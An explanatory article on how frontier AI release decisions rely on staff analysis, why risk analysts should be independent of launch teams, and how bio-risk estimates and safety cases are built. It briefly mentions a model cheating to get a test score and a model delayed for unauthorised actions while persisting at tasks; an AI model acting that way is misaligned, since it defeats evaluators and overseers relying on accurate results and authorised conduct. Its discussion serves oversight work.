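# Independent analysis behind frontier AI release decisions

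## What is decided at release, and what is staff analysis?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The abilities that make such a model worth paying for, such as writing software or working through a biology problem, can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. So someone has to decide whether, when and on what terms people outside the company can use a new model. For now, the company's own leadership usually decides, although governments have begun asking to examine models before release.

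The leaders who make release decisions rarely run the tests themselves. They depend on staff analysis, which consists of estimates and options that other people prepare for them. How good that analysis is, and whether it arrives in time, depends a good deal on who does it and for whom.

### The basic terms

Anthropic's Mythos, one of the company's most capable models in 2026, is a frontier model. Release, or external deployment, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, for example by opening it to everyone with an account on the company's website. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. For example, a company deploys an unreleased model internally when its engineers use it to write the company's software.

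The word "deployment" is ambiguous on its own. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, reports that most uses of "deploy" it examined allow a broader reading than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. A promise to test a model "before deployment" can therefore mean before staff start using it or before customers do, and the two may be months apart.

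A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and the ones discussed here mainly test for abilities that could enable severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes one example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Biology experts help write questions about dangerous work, and testers compare the model's long answers with experts' answers. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protection. In biology, OpenAI set its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Of the twelve companies whose policies METR surveyed in December 2025, nine used such thresholds.

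Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse requests for weapon recipes or limiting who may log in. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is seldom zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. Even if a company has trained its model to refuse, someone with a working attack could still get a weapon recipe.

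A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A reader might learn from one that the model crossed a biology threshold and that the developer added a filter in response. The card informs outsiders of a decision the developer has already made, so the people who made that decision had to rely on earlier information.

### A release as a series of commitments

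Releasing a model involves several decisions, though press coverage tends to treat it as one event with a date. A developer decides separately whether to start a large training run, use the model internally, give selected outsiders limited access, open general access and, in some cases, publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Each is a go/no-go decision, meaning a decision to proceed, change the terms, delay or cancel. In November 2026 Anthropic was holding back at three of these points. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before its researchers use a newly trained model to work on future ones.

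How much a developer can take back differs a lot from one commitment to the next.

A company can stop a training run halfway or shelve the finished model, but it cannot recover the money and computing time it has spent. Some of the risk also arises before anyone proposes a launch. The model's weights are worth stealing, which is why eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey covered their security. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, which is above "High", needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

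Internal use of a model is only partly reversible. A company can easily withdraw staff access, but the code and research results staff produced with the model may already be part of the company's systems or its next model. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment for this reason. Internal use is also riskier in some respects than external use of the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal model, unlike a customer chatbot, may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs.

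**Limited access.** In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos only to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it then added another 150 organisations. Limited access is the easiest commitment to undo as long as the model runs on servers the developer controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of deployers on a hosted service, where the provider can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. OpenAI used staged release as early as 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms in between.

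A developer that opens a hosted model to general access can still withdraw that access later. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Revoking access becomes harder as customers build products on the model, and it does not undo harm that users have already caused.

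Publishing a model's weights is permanent, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that downloadable models make misuse hard to track and safety controls easier to disable. Publication also lets outside researchers study the model far more closely. Developers do not always control when it happens. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them twelve days after hosted access began.

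If the steps that are hardest to reverse got the most careful analysis, that analysis would come before training, before internal use and before publishing weights. Public attention and much of the law focus instead on the day customers get access. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US statute that Kwon and Casper examine, would be enforced only once a system leaves the company. California and New York laws do address internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external release.

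### Estimates, advocacy and the decision

Suppose a company wants to release a new model to all its customers, and the model has just crossed the biology threshold. Staff analysis for that decision has three parts.

The estimate of risk covers how likely serious misuse is with the planned safeguards in place, how bad it could be, and how unsure the analysts are about both. The estimate of required resources covers the computing capacity needed to serve users, the people needed to watch for misuse, and the security work needed to protect the weights. These demands can be large. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic postponed its training run, it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. The estimate of alternatives sets out the company's other options and the drawbacks of each.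 For example, the company could wait six weeks, admit only vetted laboratories, launch with a stricter biology filter, or drop the model. A decision-maker who receives no alternatives can only approve or reject the release, and is more likely to approve it when the product is finished and the launch date is near.

The product team will usually have its own document making the case for launch. That is proper, and the team may well know the model better than anyone, but its writers want the launch and select and arrange the facts to support it. The staff analysis may contain the same test scores, but the analyst's job is to report scores that count against the launch as prominently as those that favour it, and to say where the tests prove little.

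Deciding whether to release a model is separate from estimating its risk, because an estimate can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Established risk management keeps these steps apart. In the process Ziosi and colleagues describe, risk analysis estimates the severity and likelihood of harm. Risk evaluation then compares the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand, and the organisation releases the product only if the risk is acceptable. Who sets the criteria varies by industry. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own thresholds.

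OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows the division between staff analysis and release decisions, at least in the company's own account. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held the model back after its researchers raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The researchers could measure the persistence and count the unauthorised actions, but whoever had authority over the release had to decide where to set the bar.

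### Degrees of independence

An estimate is independent if the people who make it neither propose the release nor gain from its approval. Few analysts fully meet that standard. How close they come depends mostly on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and who sees their findings, all of which usually follow from who employs them.

| Who does the analysis | Who pays | Who can dismiss the analyst | Who sees the result |
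|---|---|---|---|
| The launch team | The developer, from the product budget | The executive in charge of the launch | The launch team, then whoever it chooses to brief |
| A separate internal team | The developer, from another budget | Senior executives, perhaps including the one who decides | The decision-maker directly; outsiders only if the company publishes |
| A board committee with its own staff | The developer, from funds the board controls | The committee | The directors, who can question the chief executive |
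| A paid outside evaluator | The developer, under a contract | The developer, by ending the contract or the access | The developer; the public as far as the contract allows |
| A government body | Taxpayers | Ministers or agency heads | Officials; the developer and the public as law and policy provide |

Individual companies can depart from this. A developer could, for instance, require the board's consent to dismiss the head of its internal risk team, which would move that team closer to the position of a board committee's staff.

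Outside evaluators are the hardest to classify because "external" covers very different arrangements. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. An evaluator on those terms may be less free than a well-protected employee. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate, and announces employee-like access for a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish its findings on risks without Anthropic's approval, though the company may insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started,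 need approval to publish.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison holds for access but not for appointment, because a bank does not pick its supervisor, while Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters notes, choose who reviews them.

Government reviewers are not employed by the developer, but they depend on it for information and time. Under the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026); an earlier draft had 90 days. Analysts further from the launch tend to know less about the model. Solaiman observes that developers are the most likely to understand their own system,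 but that one organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to judge its wider effects. So a more independent analyst is not necessarily better, and a company may need several.

### When analysis helps

Even excellent analysis improves a release decision only if the person deciding receives it before committing to a choice, understands it, and could choose differently because of it.

A government review in the last month before release can inform the decision on general access, but it comes too late for the training run and quite possibly for internal use, since staff may have worked with the model for weeks. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would move the assessment to before training or internal deployment begins. Even an early assessment can become outdated because, as Kwon and Casper point out, companies can modify internal systems continuously, with no version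 number to show when earlier tests no longer apply to the model in use.

How well a decision-maker understands a risk depends partly on the format in which it is reported. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express a risk as a single word such as "moderate", as a matrix or as a probability distribution. A chief executive can quickly read a single word, but she cannot tell from it whether the analysts are confident or guessing. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can also compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

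Whether analysis could change the choice depends on what the decision-maker has left open. If the company has announced a date and promised the model to its largest customers, an unfavourable estimate has to outweigh those commitments. It helps to write down in advance the conditions for halting. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. A favourable analysis still counts as able to change the choice if an unfavourable one would have stopped or altered the launch. Decision theory has a standard tool for quantifying this, called the value of information. This ability to change the choice is difficult to verify from outside, because a launch that went ahead after serious study looks much like one that was never in doubt.

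## Why should the analysts be independent of the people who want to launch?

People who propose a project tend to underestimate what it will cost and what could go wrong, sometimes by mistake and sometimes deliberately. The best measurements of this come from construction and weapons buying, where researchers can compare an estimate with the final bill. The evidence on safety comes mainly from accident inquiries, which show in detail how sound advice failed to prevent an accident but not how often that happens.

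### Honest error and deliberate understatement

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called the honest error the planning fallacy. They noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even after missing many deadlines, and that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. They blamed what they called the internal approach, in which planners think through the parts of their own project. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. In the external approach, now usually called the outside view, planners set these details aside and start from how long similar projects took.

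People who know the outside view often fail to use it. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalled assembling a team to write a textbook and asking a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had already known about those teams when he made his forecast, yet it was as optimistic as everyone else's. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe the planning fallacy in the same way, as holding fairly pessimistic general beliefs while making an optimistic forecast for the task at hand. Reminding a launch team that launch teams are usually optimistic may therefore achieve little.

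*The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2008) reviewed existing experiments and reported that people plan worse when they have an incentive to finish quickly, and better when they have an incentive to predict accurately. An analyst outside the launch team can have the incentive to be accurate without the incentive to finish quickly. But outsiders tend to overestimate how long someone else's task will take.

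Planners also understate costs on purpose. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) gives the usual explanation, which is that planners and local governments know nobody would approve the project at its real price. Researchers call this strategic misrepresentation. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a similar pattern in the Pentagon, which started more weapons programmes than it could afford. The resulting competition for money encouraged low estimates, optimistic schedules and silence about bad news. Better forecasting courses would not fix deliberate understatement, because the planners already know their figures are too low.

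### Forecasting from past cases

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, and his colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 45% more than estimated at the time of the decision to build, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. If the errors were innocent and random, some forecasts would have been too high, and forecasters would probably have learned from their mistakes.

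His remedy, reference-class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky had set out five steps, using a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases with known outcomes, such as books on the same topic. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely, but a broad one contains more data.
2. Work out the average for the class and how widely the outcomes vary. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
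3. Ask the expert for an estimate based on this particular book. Suppose she says 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes. If she could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough measure of her accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
5. Move her estimate towards the average to match. The result is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

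An expert with no ability to predict sales should give the average. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman recommended a similar procedure to business executives in 2003. In *The outside view*, Collins cites later work by Lovallo and colleagues on private-equity investments, in which an outside view performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

Public-works planners use a simpler version. They look up how far similar projects overran and add enough money to reach a chosen chance of staying within budget. Britain made this compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that date with an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects, and found that the average overrun had fallen from 38% to 5%. However, the earlier group was not limited to transport. Part of the fall is also automatic, because a project with a bigger budget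 is less likely to exceed it even if it costs the same. Individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method corrected the average error much better than it predicted the cost of any one project.

Park's comparison of British projects with 68 American ones that did not use the method helps somewhat. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

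Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political or financial motives were the main cause. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce every kind of bias as long as an independent agency carried out the check. Independence matters because a proposer who runs the procedure can choose past projects that make the proposal look good. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, describes a multibillion-dollar rail project whose official forecast differed so much from the record of similar projects that a major investor backed away.

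### Independent estimates in US defence

The Pentagon has used separate cost estimators for more than fifty years. In December 1971 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, saw a chart of the estimated cost per pound of the F-14 fighter's airframe. As Acquisition Talk's *The birth of independent government cost estimation* (2021) recounts, the official estimate had grown three- or fourfold in under two years and now closely matched an earlier "parametric" estimate, which analysts had based on the costs and features of past aircraft. Five days later Packard ordered an independent parametric estimate for each major review of a weapons programme.

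Congress made independent cost estimates a legal requirement in 1983. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 then gave the job to a new office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), whose director the Senate confirms. Under the U.S. Code's section *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, an official must consider a lifetime cost estimate made or approved by CAPE's director before letting a major programme enter full development or production, but can still choose a different figure. The U.S. Code also lets the director comment on flaws in a military department's own estimate.

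CAPE also has a role before anyone has settled on a particular weapon, when an analysis of alternatives compares the proposed system with other ways to meet the same need, such as upgrading existing aircraft. The service that wants the weapon usually runs the study, but CAPE writes its guidance and can insist on options the service dislikes. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university, says the deciding official then sends a full matrix of options to CAPE and other senior offices and gives them the access they need to do their own analysis.

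The most direct test of these estimates' accuracy is *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005). They started with 63 programmes approved between 1985 and 1998 but found usable records for only 25. In eight of these, the independent estimate was more than 10% above the military service's own. The service's estimate did prove too low in six of those eight, though in two of the six the independent estimate was too low as well.

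The other 17 programmes are less reassuring than they first appear. The two estimates roughly agreed, and McNicol and colleagues rated both acceptable in 14 cases. But only ten of those programmes had stayed within 25% of the estimate. The researchers counted the other four as acceptable because they judged that something other than the estimate had caused the overrun. They call their results indicative rather than definitive, which seems right.

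Critics of independent estimates argue that higher budgets are self-fulfilling, because programmes spend whatever they receive. McNicol and colleagues could examine this in only one of the 25 programmes, the only one the Pentagon had funded entirely on the independent estimate. That estimate was nearly double the military service's own estimate, and the programme still overran it by 20 to 25%.

So the independent estimates were useful, but officials seldom budgeted on them. GAO found the same in three satellite programmes:

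| Programme | Programme office's estimate | Independent estimate | Figure officials adopted | Estimate in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEHF (communications) | $6.0bn | $8.7bn | $6.0bn | $6.1bn |
| NPOESS (weather) | $7.2bn | $8.8bn | $7.2bn | $11.4bn, for four satellites instead of six |
| SBIRS High (missile warning) | $5.7bn | $5.6bn | $3.6bn | $10.2bn, for three satellites instead of five |

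The independent analysts were not always closer to the actual cost. By 2006 the cost of AEHF had not risen to their figure. For SBIRS High, the programme office and the independent analysts agreed, but the programme received $2 billion less than either had estimated. Pentagon estimators told GAO that the services rarely used independent estimates in their budgets. Programme offices knew this, so they had no reason to change how they worked. GAO (1984) had already urged the department to make fuller use of its independent estimators' recommendations.

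Enforcement seems to have mattered as well. McNicol and colleagues report that average cost growth fell from 30% for programmes approved in 1970–73 to 16% over the following decade, after independent estimates began. The share of programmes that overran by more than 30% fell from 40% to 20%. It rose back to 38% for programmes approved in 1993–97, when the department kept the policy but applied it less strictly.

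### Challenger and Columbia

Safety advice can fail in much the same way. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After that launch, they had found that hot gas had blown past a seal.

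NASA managers, who had already postponed the flight several times, attacked the recommendation. One asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering changed his position, and the company recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

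The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who gave final approval had never heard about the engineers' objection. The analysis also had a weakness, because that evening's discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the flights without seal damage, the link with temperature was much clearer. Seals had heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

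Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and management at around 1 in 100,000.

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers were working towards a fixed date for a space station launch. They had in effect required the engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

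The board called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on any exceptions to them and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would have had much more power than CAPE has. A Pentagon official can ignore an independent estimate after considering it, but a shuttle manager who needed an exception would have had to persuade the authority to grant it.

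### When the conclusion comes first

Hiring an independent reviewer is not enough if everyone involved already believes the system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write them too. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years before the accident.

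Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork to support that conclusion. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards it listed "open" but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought competent work would have caught the fire risk. He proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case" so that the people writing it would start by looking for dangers, and he wanted the documents to be short enough to use.

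QinetiQ was a separate company from the manufacturer, so it would have looked fairly independent on an organisation chart. But it had worked with the other two organisations for years on a project that all three wanted to complete. An independent analyst needs time to do the work and some reason to look for bad news.

One simple way to supply such a reason is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job in a meeting is to argue against the favoured option. David Schweiger and colleagues tested this with groups of business students in 1986. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

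Real disagreement seems to work better than a devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who actually held a minority view prompted more original thinking than assigned devil's advocates, who could lead the others to think up more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that real disagreement also did more to make groups look for evidence against their preferred choice. These were short exercises in which nobody's career was at risk, so they are weak evidence of whether people will speak up in a real company. Thiokol already had engineers who really disagreed, and its managers overruled them.

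### What carries over to AI releases

AI companies face similar incentives. A launch team estimates the risks of its own product, on a deadline that depends partly on rivals, and its members often own shares in the company. The forecasting methods are harder to apply to AI because there are few past cases from which to estimate how much harm a new kind of model will do.

Kahneman and Tversky faced a similar problem with novel products, and suggested predicting something that different projects have in common. Nobody can look up how often models like this one have led to a biological attack, but a developer could count how many of its past releases had a dangerous ability or a way around a safeguard that its own tests missed and outsiders found within three months. If six of the last ten did, the chance that the current tests have missed something is probably nearer 60% than the 5% a confident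 team might give. This would measure how reliable the tests are, not how bad the consequences could be.

Intuition is also least trustworthy about the most severe outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer fell outside those ranges more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, because they make similar predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right. AI analysts can get this feedback on jailbreaks, but not on catastrophes.

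Frequent releases help with this by supplying new cases quickly, but they may leave an analyst only weeks to examine a model, whereas the Pentagon's estimators work on programmes that run for a decade or more. Independent analysts who begin when the model is finished will mostly be checking the launch team's work. They need to be in place before training ends to do their own analysis and to compare the release with its alternatives while those are still open.

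AI also has no settled measure of harm. McNicol and colleagues could judge whether an estimate was right because the Pentagon records what it spends and Congress had decided that cost growth above 25% called for special justification. A developer that delays a release because of a warning may never learn whether the warning was correct. Good analysts therefore have trouble building a track record, and an impatient executive can easily dismiss them.

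One of GAO's 2006 recommendations would work without such a measure. GAO asked that officials who pass over an independent estimate write down their reasons and explain how the two estimates differ. The Pentagon objected that this would limit its flexibility. An AI company could adopt the same rule for any release that its independent analysts advise against, and its board could then compare the stated reasons with what happened.

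## How is the estimate of risk prepared?

Analysts usually estimate the risk of a new model in five steps. They describe how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, test whether it has the necessary abilities, compare the results with a threshold, test the safeguards, and estimate the risk that remains. An early mistake can spoil careful work later. This can happen, for example, when analysts assess the risk that a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus will ask a chatbot for help.

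### From a threat to a test

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) examines attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Such an attacker faces three barriers: learning which virus could cause an epidemic, acquiring the laboratory skills to make it, and carrying out the plan without getting caught. An AI model that removes one barrier may add little risk if the other two remain.

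The threat model also has to define "novice", because the definition determines whom the analysts should test. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns people with basic technical training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "novice" for people with less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. A model might greatly help a science student in a good laboratory but be nearly useless to someone working at home.

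The analysts then choose their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds:

| Assessment | What testers might do for the novice threat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Check whether the model scores lower on biology questions than an older model the developer judged safe enough | Days |
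| Bottleneck | Check whether the model can supply a skill that experts think novices lack, such as fixing a failed experiment | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | Ask novices to carry out safe versions of the main steps, some with the model and some without | Eight weeks of laboratory work in the trial described below |

The cheapest tests are automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can score. A developer can run them on every version of a model, even during training. Testing by experts takes longer, but experts can ask the model follow-up questions and judge whether its advice would work in practice. Only a study with human participants measures whether the model changes what novices achieve.

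Developers usually start with benchmarks and move to deeper tests if the scores come close to a threshold. This saves time, but benchmarks can miss important changes. Suppose a new model can look at a photograph of a dish of cells and explain what has gone wrong. That could help a novice a lot without raising the model's score on written questions. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that experts assess new kinds of ability separately, even in models with unremarkable scores.

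### What a test score means

A test normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may fail at a problem it could have solved with better prompting. Testers try to raise this bound through elicitation, which means working to get the model's best performance. They try different prompts and give the model tools. They also test versions with most of the refusal training removed, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker could unlock.

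Testers rarely find everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and worse tools than later users will have, and that small changes in wording can shift the results. Users often find better techniques soon after a release. They can also combine two models that testers examined separately, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. Some developers allow for this by adding a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

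However, a lower bound on a model's ability is not a lower bound on the harm it will do. Experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language. A model can outscore virologists on them and still be a poor teacher for a novice, who may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The bound on ability also fails if the model cheated to get its score, which has become a practical problem.

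### Thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Developers often base a threshold on the performance of human experts. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key laboratory tasks, the analysts conclude that the barrier remains. This assumes that someone well below expert level could not make the virus.

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' rules on hacking. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could cross the first threshold and not the second. For the novice threat, analysts can check a capability threshold by testing the model, but to check a harm threshold they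 must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed.

A developer can usually still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but must first add safeguards and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a hosted chatbot, the safeguards might include refusal training, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) and staff who review suspicious accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Testers might first measure what share of dangerous requests the classifier catches and how often it blocks legitimate research. They then attack the whole system. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have.

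The combined test matters because safeguards can share a weakness. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and the account reviewers miss 20%. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of dangerous requests get past both, but the figure rises to 5% if every disguise that works on the classifier also works on the reviewers.

Residual risk depends on this percentage and also on how many people would try, how persistent they would be, what they could do with the answers, and the terms of release. To account for those terms, Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use on the developer's servers. The factor is lower for vetted users and can exceed 1 for published weights. They chose the factors in their hacking example by judgement, and say that this part of their model has the weakest evidence, which is unfortunate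 because the terms of release are the part that the decision-maker controls.

### How long good evidence takes

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help novices in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half had ordinary internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence.

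The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models could have made novices somewhat less successful, or more than doubled their success rate. People with models tended to get further through the procedures, even if they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

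A launch team could not fairly cite this trial as proof that chatbots are harmless when novices use them. The researchers expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and chose the number of participants on that basis. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The laboratory was also unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and a more practised user might get more help. The trial does cast doubt on the assumption that a model with a high benchmark score is useful to a beginner in the laboratory.

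The models available to participants changed during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By 26 June 2026, a year after that session, outside testers were reporting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

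Running a trial like this before each release would delay every model by months, and the developer's rivals would probably have released newer ones by then. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically instead, to measure the general level of risk and to calibrate the faster tests. For example, if a trial shows that novices gain little from models with a certain benchmark score, analysts can interpret similar scores with more confidence, but they would still have to guess about a model that scores much higher.

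### Threshold rules and safety cases

With a threshold rule, a company can quickly conclude from test results that a model scoring below the threshold needs no extra safeguards. The rule is easy to apply and hard to bend once the company has written it down, but it does not explain why a model just below the threshold is safe.

A safety case has to give that explanation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds. A short safety case for the novice threat might contain:

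- Objective: Access to the model does not materially increase the number of novices who could make a dangerous virus.
- Argument: Novices fail mainly at hands-on laboratory work. The model cannot guide them through it even without its safeguards, so they would still fail.
- Evidence: Virologists reviewed the model's advice on failed experiments and found serious errors. Novices who used a similar model did no better than others. An outside team tried for two weeks to get better help from the model and could not.
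- Scope: The model runs on the company's servers, with a classifier screening requests. The case expires after six months, or sooner if the company trains the model further or gives it new tools.

Laying out the reasoning like this makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer could ask how similar the "similar model" was, or whether two weeks was long enough. The system also counts as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, whereas Columbia's managers had in effect asked their engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

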